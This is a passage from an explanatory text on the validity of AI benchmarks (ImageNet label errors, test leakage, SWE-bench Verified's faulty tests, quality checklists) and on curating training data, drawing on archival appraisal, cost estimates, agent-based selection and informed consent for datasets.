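Removing the label errors that Northcutt and colleagues found in ImageNet left the ranking of 34 models much the same. On the mislabelled images with a clear replacement label, however, correcting the labels almost reversed the order. NASNet, a large model, ranked first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned the labellers' habits, including their mistakes. These images made up about 2.9% of the test set once the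 researchers had set aside images without an agreed label. If the share were about 9%, ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. The reversal in the worked example could therefore happen in practice, but it is more likely with a company's own hastily labelled data than with ImageNet.

The same procedure can check any benchmark. If several good models agree with one another on an item but disagree with the answer key, the key may be wrong. People should then relabel those items, along with a random sample of the others, and recalculate the ranking without the faulty items.

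Attempts to improve a test can also create wrong answer keys. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) took five-option exam questions and used software to add five more options to each, borrowed from other questions on the same subject. On 981 questions that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered in both forms, its score fell from 93.7% to 83.1%. The model chose a borrowed option on 102 of the 115 questions it no longer got right. Its score fell much more on questions such as "which of these is not...", where a borrowed option can easily be correct as well. Bayram concludes that the lower scores are no evidence that the new test measures knowledge better, and advises against using them to rank models.

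### Test questions in the training data

Test items have to be new to the model, but training data from the web may include a public benchmark and its answers. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring what Matters* that this is likely even when developers act in good faith. They also describe a slower form of leakage, in which a whole field spends years trying to improve on one test and keeps the methods that suit it. Scores can then rise faster than ability even if no model was trained on the answers.

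One sign of leakage is that a model can recite a test item from a short hint. Another is that its score drops on new questions of the same kind, as happened with GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school maths problems. The new questions have to be as hard as the old ones, or the drop isn't evidence of leakage. Leakage is also hard to rule out, since a model may have learned from an item that it can't recite.

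To help keep a test out of training data, benchmark makers can keep some items private, encrypt the published ones, or include a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can search for to find and exclude the test. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) point out in *BetterBench* that a canary string works only if developers cooperate by looking for it.

### Weak construct validity

A benchmark might have modest claims, correct answer keys and no leaks, and still test the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe a trait such as extraversion directly and so have to justify each questionnaire as a measure of it. "Reasoning" and "harmlessness" in a language model can't be observed directly either, so benchmarks for them need the same kind of justification.

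Bean and colleagues carried out the largest review of how benchmark makers handle validity, meaning whether a benchmark measures what it claims. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, used keywords and a language model to cut these to 522, and had 29 experts read those. This left 445 papers, each introducing or substantially changing a benchmark for language models. About 78% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just over half of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16% used statistical tests or margins of error to compare models.

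These figures are probably roughly right but not exact. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference, including some of the most influential.

Bean and colleagues give examples of how validity fails. Questions from AIME, an American maths competition that bans calculators, use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed require answers in a fixed format, and a model that gets the answer right but misplaces a bracket receives no credit. A team can detect this by testing formatting separately. It can also read the wrong answers, because if most of them are due to something other than the ability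 in question, the benchmark is measuring that instead.

Bean and colleagues also reviewed GSM8K point by point. Its creators wrote new problems and had people check them. They also noticed that arithmetic errors could obscure a model's reasoning, so they gave their own model a calculator. They did not keep any problems private or analyse the errors. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of primary-school maths, but advise more caution in treating it as a test of logical reasoning.

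Researchers can check a benchmark by comparing its scores with those from other benchmarks that claim to measure the same ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two criteria from psychology. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If models that do well on one maths test do badly on another, at least one of the tests measures something else. Discriminant validity is probably harder to show, because models with more training tend to improve at everything at once.

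### Quality checklists

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist, which they want makers to publish with each benchmark, explaining any item they skipped. Reuel and colleagues had already used a longer one to grade existing benchmarks. They drew up 46 criteria from published research and from interviews with more than 20 people, including policymakers, developers and users. The criteria cover four stages:

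- Design: for example, whether the makers define the ability, involve experts in the subject, and report how well people and random guessing do.
- Implementation: whether outsiders can get the code and data and reproduce the published results.
- Documentation: whether the makers describe how they built the test, its limitations and its licence.
- Maintenance: whether the code still works and somebody answers questions about it.

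At least two of the researchers graded each of 24 benchmarks, giving 15 points for meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for only mentioning it and 0 otherwise. They considered an average of 10 reasonably good. The benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation, 9.6 for maintenance and 6.2 for implementation. Seventeen of the 24 had no easy script for reproducing the original results. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects that nearly every developer was reporting at the time, had the lowest score, 5.5. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scored 11.0.

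Fourteen of the benchmarks came without repeated runs or any measure of uncertainty. On a test of 500 items, a score of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points either way from the choice of items alone, so a two-point lead in a press release may be due to chance. Test settings also affect scores. The Decoder reports that one model's score on a version of GPQA varied between 74% and 80% depending on how the testers configured it.

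A benchmark can get a high grade from BetterBench without being valid. Reuel and colleagues leave out construct validity, which they say would take experts in each subject to judge. Every criterion also has the same weight, so commenting the code counts as much as defining the ability under test. Still, most of the faults BetterBench checks for take little work to fix, and a user who can't rerun a benchmark is unlikely to find its deeper faults.

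### SWE-bench Verified

For about a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of how well AI models write software. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, consists of real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the project's code and has to write a fix. The grader then checks the fix by running tests that the model can't see, mostly written by the people who originally fixed the bug.

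Many of the problems in the benchmark SWE-bench were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI hired software developers to review 1,699 of them. Three people reviewed each problem, and OpenAI published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The evaluation group Epoch AI later examined the new version and called its error rate relatively low.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives faulty tests as one of two reasons. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For instance, one set of tests called a function named get_annotation, which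 the bug report didn't mention, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In 26 more, the tests covered extra features. One report described a single bug, while the tests checked the fixes for three.

The 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked out the problems that its model had trouble solving. But the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16.4% of the full 500. If they are close to impossible, as OpenAI says, a model could hardly score above 84% without cheating, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

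The other reason is leakage. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning mentioned an option that the project's developers added in a later version. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

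OpenAI concludes that rising scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. The examples leave little doubt that the models had seen some of it, but they don't show how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI competes on this ranking and had a motive to discredit it, but it published the evidence for others to check, and its own model was among those implicated.

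Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, as it stood in September 2026, labels the benchmark "Flawed". The page still gives Epoch's earlier estimate that 5–10% of the problems, or 25 to 50, are faulty, well below OpenAI's 82. It also shows that scores depend on the testing set-up as well as the model. Epoch deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix, so that models can't look it up. In February 2026 it upgraded the software through which models run commands and edit files, along with other settings, and scores rose significantly.

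A fix can also pass every test and still be bad work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, paid four maintainers of three of the projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them. This is a direct but small check of construct validity, covering 95 of the 500 problems. Maintainers also care about style and how easy the code will be to maintain, which the automatic grader doesn't measure.

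OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on its public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too. Experts can also write faulty items. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems written by mathematicians, and an audit for its second version corrected errors in 42% of them, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

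Since a replacement can be as faulty as the original, regular inspection may help more than a search for the perfect test. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that nobody should publish a ranking without an audit trail consisting of the results of any audits, the hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leakage, and a second score on a cleaner subset. The second score would have exposed the problem in the worked example at once. Epoch AI has begun to do some of this for other people's benchmarks. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announces a series of reviews that audit their quality.

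### Which faults a useful test can be forgiven

Defenders of benchmarks reply that an imperfect test that everybody shares is far better than none, and history supports them. In the mid-1980s, researchers in speech recognition and translation began to compare their systems on common data with a common scoring rule. They could then get results every hour instead of twice a year, and could see steady small gains. Before the US government released a shared set of faces in the 1990s, buyers had no sound way to compare face-recognition programs. Raji and colleagues, who tell this history, also credit ImageNet with making the rise of deep learning possible. OpenAI maintains that SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal of progress when it was new. Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking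 To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

A benchmark with a moderate number of wrong answers in its key is still acceptable if people use it only to compare models and the gaps between them are large. ImageNet's model rankings held up despite a label error rate of nearly 6%. Artificial tasks are also acceptable in early research when the alternative is to measure nothing. Leakage of test data is acceptable only if every model has seen about the same amount of the test, which outsiders can rarely establish.

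The defence is much weaker when someone relies on the score itself, as in a safety assessment. A test that rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable than it is, so a developer might release a dangerous model believing it could not do much harm. Leakage inflates scores, but the two errors may not cancel out. A benchmark's usefulness also does not justify claiming that it measures more than it does, because its makers could drop the claim and keep the test.

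Whether a benchmark measures what it claims does not depend on consent. A face-recognition benchmark can rank programs accurately even if its makers took every photograph without permission, and correcting its labels would not help the people photographed.

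## Appointing curators and writing a collection policy

Audits and benchmark checks begin after someone has chosen the data. In "Lessons from Archives", Jo and Gebru propose that trained curators choose it, following instructions written before collection starts.

### What Jo and Gebru would borrow from archives

Jo and Gebru place ways of collecting data on a scale by how closely people supervise them. At the laissez-faire end, a team keeps nearly everything its software collects from the web, as face-recognition developers did with photographs from Flickr. Curatorial archives are at the interventionist end, such as the Hoover archives at Stanford, which collect only material on twentieth-century wars and revolutions. Community archives, in which the people represented choose and describe the material, fall in between.

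No position on the scale suits every project, and Jo and Gebru don't claim otherwise. They object to teams taking whatever data is easy to get. Judging only by titles, they counted at least 21 papers on Twitter, other social media or online news at one language-technology conference in 2019. A model trained on such a source learns the habits of the people who use it. Reweighting the data later can't fully correct this, because some material never reached the web. At the end of the Second World War, for example, Gestapo officers burned their records to avoid prosecution.

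The proposal takes something from archives in each of five areas:

- Inclusivity: a public mission statement says which subjects or groups a dataset is for, and the dataset stays open to additions that fit it.
- Consent: outreach programmes look for people whom existing data leave out, and contributors can mark what is sensitive.
- Power: institutions form consortia to share data and the cost of looking after them.
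- Transparency: staff record what they add and remove, and more than one person reviews each decision.
- Ethics and privacy: data collection becomes a full-time career with a professional code.

Most of this comes together in appraisal. Jo and Gebru interviewed archivists at Hoover in April 2019 and set out the process there in four steps:

1. A mission statement names the topics that the archive exists to document.
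2. A collection policy says what the archive collects within those topics, what it doesn't, and where staff should look.
3. In appraisal, a curator judges a particular group of sources. Does it fit the mission? How rare is it, is its origin authentic, and what will it be worth to later generations?
4. In processing, staff go through the accepted material by folder or document, index it, and discard anything irrelevant or too private.

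Committees handle the first two steps, and professional curators and processors handle the others. Suppose a family offers the archive a trunk of letters from a soldier of the First World War. The letters fall within the archive's mission. Its collection policy might be to seek letters from ordinary soldiers because it already has plenty from officers. A curator then checks who has kept the trunk since 1918 and whether other archives hold anything similar. Finally, someone going through the folders finds a living relative's medical papers and removes them. A web-scraping project usually has some version of the last step, such as automatic filters, but often has nothing equivalent to the first three.

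### The WebText case

Jo and Gebru try the method on WebText, the training data for GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. WebText consists of about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. To build it, OpenAI collected the web pages linked in Reddit posts that had at least three more votes for than against. OpenAI also blocked forums with sexually explicit or offensive content, and removed Wikipedia because it appears in many tests.

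Reddit's voters therefore did the appraisal without knowing it. Their votes are a doubtful guide to quality, since automated accounts vote too and early votes influence later ones. A 2013 Pew Research Center survey, cited by Jo and Gebru, found that Reddit's American users were disproportionately young, male and urban. This probably skews WebText's topics more than its authorship, because Reddit users chose the pages but mostly didn't write them.

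Jo and Gebru first draft a mission statement for WebText as it is. The statement gives the dataset's source, size and purpose, which was to collect a large amount of varied text for research on language models, not for commercial use. They describe the collection as "completely non-interventionist" apart from the vote threshold and the removal of Wikipedia. They don't mention the blocked forums, which shows how easily such a document can be inaccurate. Publishing the statement would have left WebText unchanged, but it would have warned a company that wanted to build a product on the data, and shown anyone offering more text what would fit.

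Their second draft is for a new dataset to complement WebText. Its mission is to collect the English of people in the United States who seldom write online, especially colloquial English from people of different classes, education levels, ages and immigration statuses. A collection policy then lists the gaps to fill: older generations, women, rural areas, places with poor internet access, and immigrant neighbourhoods. Curators would first check whether community archives already hold suitable material. Where they don't, the project would collect oral histories by sending out recording kits or staff. A committee that includes outside experts would decide what to do about private or extremist material and text that attacks people for their race or gender.

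Such a dataset would be small. An hour of speech at 150 words a minute comes to 9,000 words, or about 50 kilobytes of text. The project would need some 8,000 hours of recordings to reach even 1% of WebText's size, and at that proportion of the training data they might have little effect. They could be very useful as a test, however, since a few hundred hours would be enough to show whether a model understands rural or elderly speakers worse than others. Some of the dataset makers Zhao and colleagues interviewed had turned to small evaluation datasets because of the same conflict between careful collection and size.

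### Four claims behind the proposal

Jo and Gebru's case for importing these institutions depends on four claims:

1. Many of the harms of machine learning begin with choices about what to collect.
2. Archivists face similar choices.
3. Archives handle those choices tolerably well.
4. The same arrangements would work in machine learning.

There is good evidence that collection choices cause harm. The makers of C4, a large web-text dataset built at Google, deleted every page that contained any word on a public list of obscenities. *An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) cites a later investigation which found that the filter was ineffective against harmful language and disproportionately removed text that mentioned sexual minorities or was in African American English. One of C4's makers told Orr and Crawford (*The social construction of datasets*,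 2024) that the team had used the list unaltered because editing it would have meant "putting our own beliefs" into the dataset. But using the list unaltered put in the beliefs of whoever had compiled it. A curator with a written policy would at least have had to state the filter's purpose, and a brief check of the deleted pages would have shown that the filter wasn't serving it.

Some harms have sources other than collection, though. Jo and Gebru point out that models trained on historical books reproduce the stereotypes about Asians in those books, and a faithful collection would contain the same stereotypes. They also worry about governments using face recognition to single out minorities, and a more representative set of faces would make the software better at this. Collection is still the source of many harms, which is enough to support the argument, but even an excellent curator could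 not prevent the others.

Archivists do face similar choices. Desai and colleagues describe the collections used for a language model's initial training as informal archives. In both cases a few people select cultural material on a large scale, and their selection limits what others can learn from it. Inclusion also helps material survive. C4 comes from a snapshot of the web taken in April 2019, and so many people have copied it that its pages are unlikely to disappear, even if the original sites do. Desai and colleagues compared four such datasets and found that the makers had all made appraisal decisions, mostly in the form of filters:

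| Dataset and makers | Quality | Offensive language | Personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebText (OpenAI) | Kept pages that passed the Reddit vote threshold | Used a block list | No public account |
| The Pile (volunteers who later formed the nonprofit EleutherAI) | Ran a standard tool on the web pages and left other sources unfiltered | Mostly documented it; left out some sources on purpose | Stressed that all the data were public |
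| ROOTS (BigScience, a project of over 1,000 researchers) | Removed repetition, page code and search-engine spam | Removed documents with many flagged words, using a list for each language | Removed email addresses, social media handles and IP addresses |
| Dolma (Allen Institute for AI) | Used rules, some from earlier datasets | Used different filters for different sources | Removed email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses; accepts removal requests |

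Archivists and data curators are less alike when the material is offensive. An archivist can preserve a racist pamphlet without endorsing it by attaching a note that explains who wrote it and why, and a historian will read the two together. Archivists treat colonial records in much the same way, often with help from the groups the records insult. A language model, however, is usually trained on the pamphlet without the note. Unless developers add the explanation to the training text, a curator of training data largely has to choose between leaving the pamphlet out and giving the model an example to learn from.

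The claim that archives handle their choices tolerably well has the least support. Jo and Gebru describe archives' rules and committees but don't measure whether these lead to better collections. They acknowledge that traditional archives concentrated on governments and social elites until the rise of social history in the 1960s, and that many communities have since founded their own archives. Archival scholars call what is missing the "silences of the archives". Libraries have similar problems with their catalogue descriptions. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025), a report on a dataset made from Harvard Library's collections, discusses harmful language in the catalogue records as well as in the books.

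Archives can more plausibly claim that their mistakes are easier to find. If an archive keeps its policies and appraisal records, a critic can see that it turned down the papers of a women's union, when it did so, and on what grounds. Nobody can do that for a page that a filter deleted from WebText. This is a smaller claim than Jo and Gebru might like, but it is enough to recommend written policies and records, though not to show that a dataset chosen by archivists will be fairer than a scraped one.

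The fourth claim, that the arrangements would transfer, depends mostly on cost, how open companies are willing to be, and how much power curators would gain.

### What appraisal would cost

Jo and Gebru accept that full-time staff and careful records would be expensive at the scale of machine learning, but give no figure. A rough one is easy to work out for WebText. If a person spends one minute on each document, then

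8,000,000 minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 133,000 hours,

and at 1,800 working hours a year this comes to about 74 person-years. A team of ten would need more than seven years, and having a second person check every decision would double the work. If each person costs $100,000 a year, a single reading costs $7.4 million. A large AI company could afford that, but most universities could not.

WebText is also tiny by current standards. Olmo 3's developers had 9.7 billion web documents after removing duplicates, and reading them at a minute each would take about 90,000 person-years. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023) concludes that collections on this scale are hard to curate properly, and describes them as opportunistic samples of whatever text is public. Linguists, by contrast, used to build collections to represent a particular variety of a language.

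These figures are a worst case, because archivists don't appraise one page at a time. At Hoover, a curator judges a whole group of sources, and archivists read it more closely only after the archive has accepted it. Curators of web text could similarly appraise whole websites or publishers. Suppose a curator spends two hours on each of 1,000 websites, finding out who runs it, who writes for it and on what terms, and then reads 20 random pages from each at a minute a page. The total is about 2,330 hours, or 1.3 person-years, which is less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read WebText.

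If a curator finds no faults in twenty pages of a site, that rules out, at 95% confidence, only a fault rate above about 14%, so a site could pass even if one page in ten gave somebody's home address. The method works well for a publisher with an editor but badly for a forum or file-sharing site, where a curator can infer little about one page from another. The method also omits every site too small to be worth two hours of review, and these may include the only sites in a minority language.

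Archives that describe records in bulk have a similar problem. According to *Provenance Without Context*, a post on the archival blog Metaarchivist, the US National Archives describes a large set of microfilmed party membership cards almost entirely by series and roll. The names and birth dates on individual cards aren't transcribed, so anyone looking for one person has to go through the film. A curator who knows a dataset only by its sources would have the same difficulty if someone asked for their data to be removed.

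*The Common Pile v0.1* (June 2025) shows that curators can appraise a very large dataset source by source. It contains eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, so a curator who spent a month on each source would finish in two and a half years. For one part, the makers relied on the Data Provenance Initiative, whose members had recorded by hand the origins and licence terms of existing datasets. These records let the makers keep only datasets that were in English or code, had an open licence, drew on recognised public-domain sources and contained no model-written text. Many teams can reuse such records once someone has made them.

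Harvard Library's collection contains 242 billion tokens, more than twenty times as much text as WebText by a rough conversion. Cargnelutti and colleagues present it as a response to the shortage of good public training data whose origin is clearly recorded. It is good evidence that a library can supply text on a useful scale, but weaker evidence that curation is cheap, because generations of Harvard librarians had already chosen, bought and catalogued the books. The collection contains only published works that a university library wanted, so it wouldn't fill the gaps that Jo and Gebru found in WebText.

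Jo and Gebru propose data consortia as a way to meet the cost. Libraries have long formed groups to buy journal subscriptions together, share storage and avoid collecting the same things twice. By 2003, an international coalition of these groups had more than 170 members, and North Carolina State University alone belongs to nine consortia. Small institutions gain most, because they get access to material and equipment they could not afford alone. A machine-learning consortium could appraise a source once for all its members.

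Library consortia have also been criticized for bureaucracy, needless committees and delay. Since members pay according to their means, the richest can end up with the most influence. Jo and Gebru acknowledge these faults and add that technology companies may refuse to share valuable data with a consortium. BigScience is the closest thing to a working example. Its researchers came from 60 countries and assembled text in 59 languages for ROOTS. This shows that many institutions can build a large dataset together, but a single research workshop provides little evidence about who would pay to maintain such a dataset for twenty years.

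Jo and Gebru also argue that the expense can't be prohibitive, because large institutions have already adopted documentation such as datasheets. This is not very convincing, because a few people can fill in a datasheet in days, whereas the proposed staff would cost money every year. A better argument is that the expense depends on the collection policy. A team that can't afford to appraise a billion pages could appraise 30 sources, or collect less.

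### Secret data and powerful curators

Commercial secrecy is a harder problem because archives exist to preserve heritage and show it to people, while companies often collect data to make products and have reason to keep it from competitors. Jo and Gebru acknowledge this difference but don't resolve it, leaving the analysis of business models to others.

A company could adopt part of the proposal in secret by hiring curators, writing a policy and keeping appraisal records, and this might prevent some mistakes. But outsiders could not check the work, and the curators would answer only to their employer. A company's lawyers may object even to publishing the policy. A former Google employee who worked on C4 told Orr and Crawford that the legal department refused to let the team release the dataset, and allowed only instructions for rebuilding it from public sources. This person said Google did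 not want to be seen ranking some web content above other web content. A collection policy has to rank content this way, at least for a stated purpose.

Companies may still use well-curated public data in their research. Several dataset makers told Orr and Crawford that corporate researchers were among the main users of their public datasets, because getting permission to use a company's own data is slow and political. The maker of a dataset of Amazon reviews received questions from people inside Amazon, who were probably using it while they waited for approval. Curators outside a company can therefore influence its research without its cooperation, but they have no say in how it uses private data in its products.

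Another worry is that curators would have too much power. A small staff with a mission statement could leave out whatever they disliked, and a government or donor could pressure them. Jo and Gebru reply that review by several people at several levels spreads power more widely than the usual practice of having one engineer compile the dataset. They also propose that outside bodies audit the curators.

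The comparison with the single engineer is fair. Somebody always decides what goes into a dataset, and for C4 it was the unknown compilers of a word list. But several reviewers will not add much if they all come from the same kind of institution and share its assumptions. One interviewee told Zhao and colleagues that most of the datasets in common use come from a very small elite of universities with close ties to industry. Mission statements alone would not change that.

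Desai and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for collections of billions of pages, where full community control may be impractical. Affected groups could help write the criteria, for instance for what counts as toxic, and software could then apply them to the whole collection. This gives people outside the institution influence over step 2 of the appraisal process, where one decision affects millions of documents, and gives critics a definite text to object to. Desai and colleagues recognise the danger that the work will be unpaid or poorly paid and will fall to people who often get too many such requests already.

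### What gets in the way of careful curation

Interviews with people who make datasets show the obstacles a new profession would face. For *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford interviewed 18 dataset creators between July and September 2022, including makers of C4, LAION-5B and the GLUE benchmark. A member of the nine-person team behind C4 and the model trained on it said that "none of us was the dataset person", and that nobody had set out to make the dataset as good as possible. At Common Crawl, only one man was technically able to collect and prepare the data, and he said he had to be "very lazy" and take on only tasks he could finish quickly.

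Money and deadlines affected what went into the datasets. The makers of a video dataset of people assembling IKEA furniture wanted equal numbers of men and women but ended up with more men, because they were short of time and money and did not want to discard recordings they had already made. Size also made careful work harder, and creators of the largest datasets rarely looked at what they had collected. One said that a dataset eventually becomes "too large to audit". Many left responsibility to the lawyers, who decided what the team could release, or to the users, whom the team could not monitor.

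The people Zhao and colleagues interviewed met many of the same obstacles. One offered medical experts $75 to $100 an hour to label X-rays and other scans and had difficulty finding any. Another spent two years downloading files by hand because the websites did not allow scraping. A third worked on a clinical dataset before learning that French privacy law prevented its release. Several knew of little or no published guidance on fair collection, partly because much of it appears at conferences that machine-learning researchers don't attend. One interviewee said that nobody wants to spend millions every year maintaining a dataset after its release.

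The low status of data work makes it hard to get money or staff for any of this. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who build AI for serious purposes such as health care and conservation. They call data the "most under-valued and de-glamorised aspect of AI". They use the term "data cascades" for problems that start in the data and compound as a project goes on. In a cancer detector, for example, an early labelling mistake might surface only once the system is in use, when the people who made it may have moved on. Peer review can make matters worse. One dataset creator told Orr and Crawford that authors who describe a dataset's limitations honestly get more rejections, because reviewers copy the limitations into their reports.

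The three studies agree closely, although their samples differ. Private-sector employees were reluctant to talk to Orr and Crawford, so the secretive companies where curators might matter most are poorly represented. Zhao and colleagues spoke mostly to people in North America and Europe, and only to those who had completed at least one fair dataset. This leaves out anyone who gave up before finishing one, which suggests that the obstacles are, if anything, worse than reported. None of the studies compares projects with and without a full-time curator, so they provide stronger evidence that curators are needed than of what they would achieve.

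A full-time curator would probably help with some of these problems. No one was in charge of C4's data, and someone who stays in the job for years can learn the law, find the existing guidance and repair broken links. A curator would help less with a budget that runs out, or with regions where few people have smartphones to take pictures with. One of Zhao's interviewees recalled a client asking why the last 1% of customers should matter if the other 99% are fine, and a curator could not easily persuade such a client.

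The proposed remedies reflect this division. *Building Better Datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024) draws seven recommendations for creators from the same 18 interviews, on topics such as data quality, documentation, privacy and unintended uses. Zhao and colleagues put more weight on institutions. They want funding for maintenance, legal guidance that curators can follow without legal training, and tools for tracing who uses a dataset. Advice to creators costs less and can start immediately, but a team of nine with no dataset specialist may have nobody to follow it.

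### AI agents as curators

Software might do some of the work that people don't have the time or money to do. A June 2026 experiment by Kang and colleagues directly tested part of this work. Claude Code wrote a program to select 10,000 training examples for a model that answers questions about images. The researchers' system then trained the model on those examples, scored it on eight benchmarks and returned the results, and Claude Code tried again. Each session allowed ten attempts.

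Training on Claude Code's selections gave 59% of the improvement that comes from training on the whole pool. This was only slightly more than the 58% from LESS, a published selection method that the researchers adapted to the task, and 10,000 examples picked at random gave 37%. Agents ran the process reliably, causing fewer than ten crashes in over 500 attempts.

They were less good at thinking of new approaches. Only 27% of Claude Code's attempts used a new type of strategy; most adjusted the proportions of data from different sources. When the researchers required it to adapt a published method on every attempt, the share rose to 67%. The best selection then gave nearly three quarters of the full improvement, though one session produced less than half. The researchers used a Claude model to classify the attempts, so the percentages depend on Claude's judgement of Claude Code's work.

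In archival terms, the agents started after the first two steps. Somebody else had already decided what the pool was for and what went into it, and the agents had no collection policy to apply. They didn't have to find out where an image came from or look for people missing from the pool, and the score didn't reward them for doing so. An agent that left out a useful photograph because the person in it had complained would have gained nothing and might have lost points. Kang and colleagues warn that agents could amplify biases or remove examples from under-represented groups, and recommend that people or separate programs review any dataset an agent has chosen.

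A more relevant test would give the agent a written policy. Archivists and the agent could appraise the same few thousand documents independently, and researchers could compare the disagreements between the agent and the archivists with those between two archivists, broken down by dialect and subject. If the agent did well, the staffing estimate for WebText would fall sharply. For example, if the agent read all 8 million documents and referred 1% of them to a person who spent five minutes on each, the person's work would take about 6,700 hours, or 3.7 person-years instead of 74. The curators would also have to read a random sample of the documents that the agent had not referred, since an agent that mistook a dialect for bad English would not refer documents written in it.

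## Collecting data from people: consent, categories and pay

Where no existing source fills a gap in the collection policy, curators have to ask people for data. They must then obtain consent, decide who chooses labels such as gender or race, and treat the people who supply and label the data fairly. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives detailed advice on all three. It is written for makers of datasets that test whether computer vision works equally well for different people, and it turns the advice into a checklist of questions to discuss before collection starts. Andrews, Zhao and their four colleagues all worked at Sony AI, Sony's research arm, and later tested the advice by helping to build a dataset called FHIBE.

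Their first request is a statement of purpose, written before collection begins, because nobody can give informed consent to an undefined use. A team that writes its documentation afterwards can fit the purpose to whatever data it has.

### What informed consent requires

Andrews and colleagues break informed consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Suppose a team asks a man for photographs of himself to test face-detection software. He needs to know that the team will publish them and what strangers might do with them. The consent form has to explain this in language he understands. He must also be free to refuse or to change his mind later.

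Any of these can fail while the others hold. In one study, researchers obtained consent for photographs and trained a model to tell Uyghur, Korean and Tibetan faces apart. Critics pointed out that such a model could help the Chinese state watch Uyghurs, and it is unclear whether the participants knew this. Another project tried to reduce racial bias by recruiting homeless people of colour. They may have understood the consent form but signed it because they needed the money.

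Andrews and colleagues ask for both a guardian's consent and the person's own agreement (assent) before a team collects data from children or from adults who can't protect their own interests. If the person objects, the team should not collect the data, even if the guardian consents.

Participants should have a simple way to withdraw, with an offline option for those who rarely use the internet. A team could offer "dynamic consent", in which participants use a website to approve or refuse each new use of their data, or set up a board of participants to decide for everyone. These arrangements need staff for as long as the dataset exists, and Andrews and colleagues concede that they may not be feasible for very large datasets.

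### Why an open licence is not consent

Some dataset makers have assumed that they may use any photograph with a Creative Commons licence, which lets other people copy a work on stated terms. The copyright owner, usually the photographer, grants this licence, but it doesn't cover the privacy rights of the people in the photograph. Illinois, for instance, requires a person's consent to collect biometric data such as face measurements, and according to Andrews and colleagues this applies even to public images.

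They overstate the European position a little by treating any image of a face as biometric data. Under the preamble to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a photograph is biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that can identify the person. Consent is also only one of several legal grounds for using personal data, as they acknowledge. Scraping images of faces is therefore not automatically illegal in Europe, but a Creative Commons licence can't make it legal.

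Posting a picture in public isn't consent to its use as training data. Somebody who shares a wedding photograph expects people to look at it, and has probably never thought about machine learning. Some dataset makers offer to remove anyone who objects. FFHQ, a dataset of faces collected without consent, does this, but people can't ask to be removed if they don't know they are in it.

### The case for collecting public data without asking

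Many organisations scrape data because it is "inexpensive and familiar", according to AI Magazine (2026), which interviewed FHIBE's project lead, Alice Xiang. One better reason to scrape is that asking permission gives a veto to people who should not have one. A researcher who needed permission from every politician in a collection of speeches would lose the most embarrassing speeches. Asking permission is a similar problem for audits. Hong and colleagues examined strangers' passports and résumés without permission when they audited CommonPool, and their work served those strangers' interests.

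Asking for consent also changes what a dataset contains, because people who agree may differ from people who refuse, and the pictures they choose to submit differ from pictures found on the web. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, measured part of this effect with the Vendi score, which is higher when a collection's images are more varied. Their dataset, FHIBE, scored 69.6. Two earlier datasets collected with consent scored 28.7 and 41.9, while three collected without it scored between 86.2 and 151.2. Models also did better on FHIBE than on scraped tests for many tasks, probably because its subjects tend to stand close to the camera in the middle of the frame. A test made only of such pictures can overstate a model's reliability.

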